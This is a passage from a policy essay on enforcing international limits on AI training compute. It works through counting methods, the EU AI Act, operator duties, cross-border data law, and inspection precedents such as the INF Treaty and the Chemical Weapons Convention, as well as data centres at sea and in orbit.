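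Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that had not joined. Developers in those states could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors would be monitoring what the chips did. This is a clear advantage over export control, which has to treat a foreign customer as a risk whatever it does with the chips. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would authorise members to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Members would agree not to regard this as aggression, but non-members would have made no such promise. The draft's claim that self-defence can justify pre-emptive attacks is also legally contentious.

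### One run in two countries

Suppose that all four states in the hypothetical case have joined the draft agreement, and that the Chinese developer trains one model on all 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and Indonesia. An H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days

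After 29 days the developer has reached the limit, but each site has performed only 5 × 10²³ operations. If each host counted only the work done on its own territory, both could truthfully report a run of half the permitted size. The developer could continue until about day 58, when each site would reach 10²⁴ on its own and the model would have received twice the permitted training.

Under the draft, the two halves would still need approval before they started, because each site would pass 10²² operations within about 14 hours. Inspectors would examine the training code and would probably see that the sites were exchanging updates. But the prohibition depends on the total, so drafters have to decide which operations to add together.

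An inspection regime could count operations by site, by developer or by linked system, as the US export rule does when it adds up capacity across "linked data centers". The table shows how each method would treat four cases. In each case, one or more developers carry out a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, split equally between two sites.

| What happens | Highest count for a site | Highest count for a developer | Highest count for a linked system | Should the limit apply? |
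|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A developer trains one model at two linked sites | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A developer half-trains a model, copies it to an unlinked site and finishes it there | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| A developer trains two unrelated models at unlinked sites | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | No |
| A developer half-trains a model and sells it to another, which finishes it at an unlinked site | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |

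Counting by site misses every violation, and counting by linked system catches only the simultaneous run. Counting by developer catches the model that moves between sites, but it also flags the two unrelated models and misses the sale. The second and third rows have identical counts although only one is a violation, so even all three methods together would not distinguish them. Inspectors would need a running total for each model that stays with it when it moves or changes owners.

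The draft comes fairly close to regulating the training run or the use, wherever it happens. It treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are, so the Malaysian and Indonesian sites would count as one. Sixty-three apartments with 16 H100s each would also count as one, but inspectors would have to find them first.

The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial run. If the first developer in the last row had finished its initial run before the sale, the buyer's 6 × 10²³ operations would exceed that limit. If not, the two halves would arguably form a single run above 10²⁴. But the articles limit each run and do not explain how to add up several rounds of post-training on the same model. A developer could propose twelve rounds of just under 10²³ operations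 each. Each round would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse, but they would need to know about the earlier rounds.

Under Article IV, each government reports runs carried out by "any entity within its jurisdiction". China might have to report a run because the developer has its headquarters there, Singapore because the operator is a Singaporean company, and Malaysia and Indonesia because the chips are on their territory. The article does not give any of them the main responsibility. The draft's rules on prohibited AI research are clearer, because they forbid each state from hosting or assisting it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

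The developer should have to report the whole training run, since only the developer knows how much training it has planned and what model it started from. Its home government would pass the report to the technical body. The operator would separately report how many chips it had rented out and for how long, and the host governments would confirm where those chips were. The technical body could then compare the figures. If the developer's state had not joined the regime, the operator should have to obtain a full report from the developer before accepting the job. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by having its headquarters in a state that had not joined.

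Operators already hold some of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that cloud companies record chip-hours, hardware types and network use for billing. It also reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. This is encouraging for cooperative customers, but researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers. An operator could therefore often recognise a large training job without knowing that another provider was running part of it.

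Chips that reliably counted their own operations would solve part of this problem. H100s have counters, but these are designed for debugging and offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### Why operations are an imperfect measure of danger

A limit on operations uses the size of a training run as a proxy for the model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

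The proxy becomes less useful as algorithms improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to a 2024 estimate for language models that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report training it. After one year, the Singapore company's tenant could match its 29-day run in about ten days. The rate is uncertain and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

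For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and lets the technical body lower the limits. These provisions make the agreement much more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a better algorithm without anyone noticing. The agreement would end up regulating what some scientists could study and publish, as well as large training runs.

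Post-training also weakens the measure, because a small amount of it can add a great deal of ability. DeepSeek's published figures imply that R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, took about 147,000 chip-hours beyond the roughly 2.8 million used for the model it started from. With about 5% more chip-hours, R1 was far better at mathematics and programming problems. At 40% utilization, the additional work would amount to about 2 × 10²³ operations. The draft's post-training limit of 10²³ therefore seems about the right size to catch such work, although DeepSeek divided it into stages, some of which might have fallen below the limit.

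Developers also have plenty of models to start from. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. A developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model's training run may fall well below a threshold even though much of the model's ability comes from a run that exceeded that threshold.

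Inference is harder to regulate, since a limit on training does not cover it. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that a model could give better answers if it computed for longer before responding, and many developers have since adopted the method. If a finished model were dangerous to run, inspectors would have to check what people were using it for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training. Their draft concentrates on training partly because they judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could do enough research to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is less reliable after more than a year of further progress.

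Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, which also creates pressure to raise it. One 2025 study that Ansari cites recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to keep it focused on the most advanced models. But better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds, because a smaller run can now produce a model as capable as an older, larger one. A regulator cannot satisfy both concerns with a single threshold. The number of operations works better as a trigger for examining a model than as a final test of whether it is dangerous.

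### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has an activity-based rule in force, although it covers selling or supplying a model rather than training it. The AI Act binds companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". If the Chinese developer trains its model in Malaysia and Indonesia and then offers it to customers in France, the Act applies.

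The EU's claim of jurisdiction is fairly modest because it covers what companies supply within EU territory. Its practical effects extend much further. A developer is unlikely to train one model for Europe and another for everyone else, so it may apply some EU requirements to the training run itself.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The company responsible for the model (the "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that total or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

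The Act counts all of a model's training together and holds one provider responsible, so it does not matter how the provider divided the work between countries. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The buyer in the last row of the table, which used as much compute as the seller, would count as a provider.

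Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, test a model through its online interface or by other technical means, and request access to source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact but does not guarantee that the company will pay a fine.

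None of these powers gives EU officials a right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. Officials can ask the developer how many operations it used, but they cannot examine the racks or copy the operator's logs without Malaysia's consent. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

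The Commission can at least check whether a reported figure is plausible. For many language models, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If its developer reported 10²⁴, officials would have good reason to question the figure. But the developer also supplies the number of tokens, and could understate both figures so that they agree.

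The Act also leaves out much of what a treaty on dangerous AI would need to cover. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to models developed solely for scientific research. It also generally does not cover a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own use outside the EU. At 40% utilization, the Singapore company's 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold, ten times as long as they would take to reach the limit in the draft agreement. Even then, the Chinese developer would not have to report the model to the EU if it had trained it for China's army.

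## The case for regulating through the company that operates the data centre

An official who doubts a developer's figure for a training run could ask the data centre operator that rented out the chips. Because the operator bills its customers, it should know who used how many chips and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. If its home government orders it to keep records or refuse a customer, the order also covers its sites abroad, and no inspector has to cross a border.

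An order to the company that operates a data centre relies on the company's nationality, which gives its home state a firmer legal claim than the chip's supplier has. This approach also suits cases where customers use the chips remotely, because a change of customer should appear in the operator's accounts.

Few companies run data centres on the largest scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) names nine as the most notable of these "hyperscalers". Six are American and three are Chinese, so the two countries' governments could between them give orders to all nine.

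### Record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use data centre operators much as they already use banks and airlines. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit transfers, while airlines check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. An operator would take on similar duties for the small number of customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. It would also have to protect those models from theft.

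Record-keeping would be the easiest duty, because operators already keep usage logs for billing. Verification would use these logs to estimate how much computation a customer could have done, a method the paper calls compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the chips' peak speed by the rental time. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

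At 40% utilization the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for stricter duties. If the customer reported a single training run of 10²⁴, the operator would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for. The operator could rule out a customer with 100 chips without looking at its code, because that many chips could not have come near the threshold. In doubtful cases, the operator could also check power use, network traffic and the chips' own counters.

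A customer could still start training a model with one operator and finish with another. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones. The paper proposes watching the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer renting 10,000 chips deserves attention even if it leaves after a week. Operators could also share information about such customers, but competitors would probably have to trust one another with commercial secrets.

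Operators know much less about the content of a computation. They cannot tell which data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, unless they see the customer's code and data. Some chips have protected areas that could let a customer prove these facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024, nobody had fully tested this use in commercial data centres.

Enforcement would mean refusing or disconnecting customers who broke the rules. Operators already have the technical ability to do this. They would need a law specifying when they must do it, and customers would need a way to appeal.

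The proposal's weakest point is that it relies on operators to report honestly. Google rents out chips and trains its own models on them, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for operators. Smaller operators may just keep poor records. The Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed, for instance, did not show who had used the company's chips.

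### What governments have adopted

When the paper appeared, the United States seemed to be moving in its direction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any cluster that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. It also told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Under the rule, the department could also have barred customers from particular countries or set conditions for serving them.

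President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the customer rule as a proposal as of that March, and the Commerce Department appears never to have finished it.

The customer checks in the US export rule of November 2026 revived part of the idea for a narrower purpose. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not exempt data centres run by US companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information these checks require. Governments have taken up customer checks and refusal of service, but mainly to keep chips from particular countries. The rule omits the most original part of the 2024 proposal, which was to have operators measure training runs.

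### Whose companies run the data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power a government could regulate through its own companies. They gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They used an AI search tool to help find projects in each country and checked every entry by hand. They recorded the nationality of the company that ran each site or sold cloud services from it.

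Few sites publish their computing capacity, so the researchers used the amount invested as a proxy. Investment in the projects totalled about $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---:|---:|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country, if not China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

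US companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. Among projects that sources described as having AI uses, they ran 56% by value. These figures are good evidence that building a data centre at home does not free a government from foreign law. They also suggest that the US government could give orders to the operators of a large part of the world's computing power, wherever their sites are.

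Richardson and colleagues estimate that part at 76%. They start from an industry figure that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This result is approximate. If US companies also ran every project without an identified operator, their share of foreign investment would be 84% and the total would be about 93%. The industry figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, so it may not hold for smaller ones. The search specified "sovereign" projects, so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centres that US companies run. But China discloses little about its own sites, so the Chinese share is probably too low and the US share too high.

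Investment is also only a rough guide to capacity, since it pays for land and buildings as well as chips, and some of the projects were only plans. The market has also changed a lot since 2024. Most importantly, counting the companies that a government could lawfully regulate does not show whether they keep useful records, or what happens when the host government tells them not to comply.

### The emails in Dublin

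US law already lets officials demand records that a company holds abroad. The dispute behind that law began in 2013, when investigators in a drug-trafficking case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It agreed that its staff could retrieve them using computers in the United States, but argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which the judge had issued the warrant, did not apply abroad.

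The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* describes what followed. A district court held Microsoft in contempt, but an appeals court ruled for the company in 2016 because US laws apply only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress did so in the CLOUD Act, which became law in March 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether or not the data is stored in the country. Investigators obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

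Cloud companies often run foreign data centres through local subsidiaries. A parent company that can obtain a subsidiary's records has "control" of them, so it has to produce them.

A company facing conflicting laws can ask a US court to cancel or change the order. Under the Act, it must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign law. The foreign state must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The court then weighs the interests of both countries. Without an agreement, the company has to rely on older case law, which generally excuses it only if it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and would probably still face severe penalties abroad.

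These agreements work in both directions. US law generally forbids American companies to give the contents of communications directly to foreign governments. Those governments used to have to request them through the US government, which took about ten months on average. An agreement lifts the ban, so police in the partner country can send an order directly to the company. Each order must concern a serious crime and a specific person or account. Before an agreement can take effect, the US government must certify that the partner's laws protect privacy. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024.

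A compute treaty could copy this exchange, with each member lifting its secrecy laws so that operators could report to an international agency. Two features of the CLOUD Act would have to change. The Act is for investigations of particular suspects, whereas a compute agency would need regular reports on every large customer. Its agreements also forbid foreign governments to target Americans, so a partner could not use one to get information from Amazon about a US developer's training run. Since many of the leading developers are American, a treaty that kept this exception would leave out much of the information other members want.

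### Handing over records and opening the door

Microsoft's staff could have retrieved the Dublin emails without leaving the United States, and no American official would have entered Ireland. Inspectors, however, must enter the host state. The home state can order its company to admit them, but they still need the host state's consent, and perhaps a third state's if the site is under that state's legal protection.

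Records are better evidence about the past than site visits are. An inspector who visits in October sees the racks as they are that day, while the operator's records can show that a different customer had all of them in March. But only a visit is likely to reveal 2,000 chips that the operator left out of its records. An operator could also take its time preparing false records, and its home government could not easily tell.

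The home state could narrow this gap by requiring the company to hire auditors to count its chips abroad. The host's law might forbid this, since its government might regard auditors acting on a foreign state's orders as foreign inspectors. Having the host government compare the operator's reports with electricity use and customs records would be safer, but the scheme would then depend on the host again.

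### When the host state forbids an answer

A host state can also make it illegal to hand over records. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies data stored there unless the Chinese authorities approve. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. China's commerce ministry issued rules the same year that let it prohibit compliance with foreign laws that it thinks unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. If the ministry prohibited compliance with such a law, a Chinese developer could sue an operator that obeyed the law by cutting off the developer's access to chips it rented in Malaysia.

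The European Union's best-known measure is its 1996 Blocking Statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions, chiefly on Cuba and Iran. It applies only to the laws it lists, which do not include the CLOUD Act. Two other EU laws matter more here. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data ordered by foreign authorities. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. Data on a corporate customer's chip-hours would mostly be non-personal, so the Data Act would probably be the main obstacle.

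It is uncertain how often such conflicts arise. A US Justice Department official told Congress in 2017 that, as of 2016, the department knew of no company that had reported a conflict over emails and similar data stored abroad. That is weak evidence now, because the Chinese and EU provisions came later. When a conflict does arise, the company is likely to obey whichever government can hurt it more, as the US-owned company in France did in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

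China's authorities can still approve a transfer, and the EU laws recognise foreign orders based on an international agreement. For allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that an operator report to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information with the US government. All of these options require another government's cooperation. A treaty could secure that cooperation from every member in advance, so operator duties seem more useful as part of a treaty than as a substitute for one.

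### Changing the operator

A customer who dislikes one government's rules can rent from a company that answers to another. An operator can also move its headquarters or sell its foreign sites to a local firm. Heim and colleagues worried that if one country acted alone, the riskiest projects would go wherever scrutiny was lightest. Some states might compete for the business, as Ireland did when it used low taxes to attract multinational companies.

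A rule that looks to the ultimate parent, as the November 2026 rule does for customers, would stop an operator from escaping its duties through a new shell company, but not through a genuine sale. A large operator is unlikely to leave its home country just to avoid filing reports on a few customers, but selling one building is much easier. The best response is probably to require the buyer to accept the same duties before it can get more advanced chips, which Heim and colleagues call a "club approach". This would restore the supplier state's leverage and raise the same objections to it.

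The US licence exemption for recipients with US headquarters should help American operators expand in Malaysia and the four other countries where it applies. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also report that the president has talked about restricting US companies' data centres abroad. If he restricted them, other operators might take over those sites, and the US government would lose the authority that Richardson and colleagues tried to measure.

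The approach also favours the home states of large cloud companies. The US government could learn about customers in dozens of countries from its own companies, while most governments have no big operator to question. These governments may also suspect that the reports would be used for spying. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to demand access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts, as Heim and colleagues point out. Sending the reports to an international agency, with a copy to the host country, would ease this suspicion, but it would not give a host such as Malaysia any more say over a company in Seattle.

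### The Singapore company and its home government

In the hypothetical case, Singapore could order its company to report every customer renting more than a set amount of computing power, at home or abroad. The company's head office knows that the same customer rents at both sites, so it would report the combined total of 720,000 chip-hours for a 30-day month. At 40% utilization, that is enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Singapore could then identify a possible violation that each host might miss because it counts only its own half.

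Singapore would need its own reason to give the order. A request from Washington would probably not be enough, given Singapore's stance on foreign export controls, but a treaty obligation might be. Malaysia or Indonesia could object to the disclosure. China's Article 36 would not stop the company from reporting rental records that it kept in Singapore. But if Singapore asked the developer what it had trained, the developer might need the Chinese government's approval to answer from files stored in Beijing.

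If the company then moved its 500 Malaysian chips to a country outside the treaty, it would still have to report them, because its duty to Singapore would not depend on where the chips were. Singapore could fine the company for leaving them out of its reports, or order it to disconnect the tenant, but could not send anyone to count the chips.

The company could more easily avoid reporting on the Malaysian site by selling it to a Malaysian firm that kept the same tenant. Singapore would then receive reports on only the 500 chips in Indonesia, and Malaysia would have to decide whether to ask the new owner about the rest.

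## Who may enter a site in another country, at sea or in orbit

Malaysia could send the new owner questions about its chips and tenants, but someone would eventually have to enter the building to check the answers. Every approach to scope requires entry at some point, whether to compare a chip register with the racks or to install and test the monitoring equipment that a limit on training runs depends on. The state where the building stands controls entry, and even US export officers need its consent.

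The dispute is mostly about when the host state should consent. A government worried about cheating wants consent in advance, because a host that can stall for a week gives an operator time to remove chips or delete logs. The host may object that the building holds other people's secrets and that the host had little say in the treaty. Its position is especially awkward when the equipment belongs to a foreign company or government, because it has to admit inspectors to something it neither owns nor uses.

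### Soviet inspectors at West European bases

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were in other countries. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States had deployed 120 Pershing II missiles in West Germany and 309 cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium. It also had a base in the Netherlands with no missiles deployed. The Soviet Union had deployed 107 missiles in East Germany and 39 in Czechoslovakia.

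The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave each side a right to inspect sites in the allied "basing countries" that hosted the other's missiles, but neither superpower could grant access to an ally's territory by itself. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) told the Senate that the allies had to authorise Soviet inspections before Washington could guarantee them. American diplomats therefore negotiated a separate agreement alongside the treaty, and the five West European basing countries signed it three days after the treaty was signed.

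Under the agreement that the U.S. Department of Defense publishes as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, the United States remained fully responsible to Moscow for its bases. The host countries promised to let inspectors in and help them travel, but took on no other duties under the treaty.

Each host country also dealt directly with the Soviet Union. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), Britain granted the Soviet government inspection rights in return for a promise that Soviet officials would strictly follow the treaty's inspection rules. British law continued to apply except where those rules specifically provided otherwise. The United States likewise exchanged notes with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The two countries' own agreement with the Soviet Union allowed about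 400 American inspections across all three, according to a Czechoslovak newspaper quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia OKs Missile Inspection*.

These agreements left little room for delay. For an inspection in West Germany, Moscow notified Washington at least 16 hours before its team landed, and Washington immediately told Bonn. Once Bonn heard that the Soviets had filed a flight plan, it had 90 minutes to approve the flight. The team landed at Frankfurt and, between four and 24 hours later, named the base it wanted to inspect. The Americans then had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving the base. The inspectors had to reach it within nine hours and could normally stay for 24.

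The hosts could object to an inspector who had committed a crime in their country or the United States, or been expelled by either. They could also examine the inspectors' equipment, choose the route to the base and nominate an escort. The United States needed their consent before agreeing to any change in the inspection rules that directly affected them. But they had no right to refuse a properly notified inspection on the grounds that the timing was inconvenient.

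The INF Treaty also limited the inspections. Each superpower could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and ten a year in the last five of the thirteen years of inspections. No more than half could take place in any one basing country. Inspectors could visit only the sites that the superpowers had listed, and the treaty did not cover missiles that belonged to the host countries. West Germany, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had such missiles and later destroyed them without INF inspections.

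This last limit would make a compute agreement easier for host states to accept. Malaysia could open a Singapore company's data centre to inspectors without opening those run by Malaysian companies. But the Singapore company could then avoid inspection by selling the site to a Malaysian firm.

The INF Treaty dealt better with equipment that was moved before the rules took effect. It counted a country as a basing country if missiles, launchers or their support structures had been there at any time after 1 November 1987, five weeks before signature (Reagan Library, 1987). A last-minute withdrawal would therefore not have removed the country from the inspection rules. No such baseline applied when the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals in 1990. A compute treaty could similarly cover any building that had held a large cluster at any time after a set date before signature.

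The INF agreements are good evidence that a host state will consent in advance to inspection of somebody else's equipment, even by a rival, but weaker evidence that Malaysia or Indonesia would do so. The hosts in 1987 were military allies of the state being inspected, and those in Western Europe strongly supported a treaty that removed missiles aimed at them. The inspected sites were also military bases where one government controlled everything of interest, whereas a commercial data centre may hold the secrets of a hundred customers who have no part in the treaty.

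### Host states under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts host-state rules in the main treaty. Each member must destroy chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are "in any place under its jurisdiction or control", according to the text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines the inspected state as the state whose territory the inspectors enter, a state with jurisdiction or control over some other place, or a state that has a facility on another state's territory.

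If a member's facility is on another member's territory, the facility's state carries out the duties of the inspected party and the host must help. If the host is not a member, the facility's state must take "all necessary measures" to persuade it to accept the inspectors. If the host still refuses, the facility's state must show that it took those measures. The annex also requires a member to try to obtain access for inspectors to any site on its territory that a non-member controls.

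These rules would suit compute fairly well, although "facility of a state" would need a definition. A laboratory run by the Singapore government in Indonesia would clearly qualify, but a data centre run there by a private Singapore company might not. Drafters could solve this by covering facilities run by a member's companies. Singapore would then have to seek access even if Indonesia stayed outside the treaty, though its duty would end if Indonesia refused.

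Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block an inspection alone. The chemical weapons rule seems much better, because a suspected state cannot take part in the decision and would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection.

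The inspected state can protect secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms inspectors see. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

Two of these rules would work badly in a data centre. Logging off the computers could end the activity inspectors came to examine. The other rule lets a state keep inspectors outside the final boundary of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving during that time, which helps if someone is removing drums of chemicals or racks of servers, but not if the operator is deleting a model. A compute treaty would need an order to preserve logs and stored data, effective as soon as the agency named the site, much as the INF Treaty stopped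 missiles from leaving.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the decades since the convention took effect. Members may have found that consultations were enough, or feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The unused procedure might still deter some cheating. But governments may not make accusations even when a treaty lets them, so a compute regime would do better to rely on routine visits.

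### Data embassies

The host state of a data embassy agrees in advance not to enter it. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important government databases there in case an attack or disaster disabled the originals. The premises are inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The two governments wrote their own agreement because the ordinary law on embassies protects diplomatic missions and does not address servers in someone else's data centre.

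An inspector would therefore need Luxembourg's permission to enter the country and the building, and Estonia's permission to enter the protected room. If both countries had joined a compute treaty, they could consent in advance. If only Luxembourg had joined, it would be responsible for a site that its own police could not enter. A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's on places controlled by non-members would require Luxembourg only to try to arrange access.

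Estonia's servers hold backups and are an unlikely place for a large training run. Saudi Arabia has considered a much broader arrangement. In April 2025 its communications regulator sought public comment on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which set out three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a "private" hub for its own use, with privileges and immunities. A company could run an "extended" hub under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual" hub, a local provider would run the data centre, but customers' data would come under a chosen foreign state's law. The draft had no legal force, and a final law could change these terms.

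The extended hub matters most for inspections. Suppose an American company ran 50,000 chips near Riyadh under US law. A treaty that assigned sites by territory would make Saudi Arabia responsible, but Saudi Arabia might reply that it had given up the relevant authority, while the United States might say that the building was in Saudi Arabia. The treaty could avoid this dispute by forbidding members to grant another state such protection for a site unless that state had accepted inspection there. It could also set a deadline for adding this condition to existing agreements.

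### Ships and offshore platforms

A data centre at sea is plausible because seawater is good for cooling. Microsoft sank a sealed cylinder with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and recovered it two years later. The cylinder lay close to the coast, where the law is simple. A state has sovereignty over its ports and the sea within 12 nautical miles of its shore, so its consent would normally be enough for an inspection there. Out to 200 nautical miles, it also has exclusive jurisdiction over platforms used for economic purposes.

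On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a foreign warship to stop and board a merchant ship only on reasonable suspicion that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it really shares the warship's nationality. Suspicion of a prohibited training run is not one of these grounds. Other states may not board warships or government ships on non-commercial service, so they could not inspect a cluster that a navy had put on one of its ships.

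States can agree by treaty to additional grounds for boarding ships. Under a 2004 agreement meant to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, the United States may ask Liberia for permission to board a suspect Liberian-flagged ship. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, US officials may board. A compute treaty could treat silence the same way, so that a small ship registry without staff on duty at night could not block an inspection by failing to reply. The treaty would bind only flag states that signed it, and an owner could move the ship to the registry of a state that had not.

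Port states could inspect some of these ships. A merchant ship that enters a foreign port comes under the port state's authority, and the port state can refuse entry to any ship that rejects inspection. A floating data centre might stay at sea for years, but it would eventually need repairs, and its owner would probably want newer chips long before the hull wore out. Members could refuse to sell it repairs or chips. Inspectors who saw the ship only every few years could count its chips, but they would need continuous records to know what had been trained on them between visits.

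### Data centres in orbit

Satellites in orbit are hard to visit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives states no right to visit each other's. Its right of visit covers only stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on the basis of reciprocity. The state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and must also authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space.

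The first launches were small. In May 2025, a Chinese company and a state-backed laboratory launched 12 satellites designed to process data in orbit. That November, the US company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100. Running at 40% of its theoretical peak, that chip would take about 80 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the draft AI treaty prohibits a training run. Companies plan to launch far more. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Although the application is poor evidence of how many will fly, it is a good reason to settle the inspection rules early.

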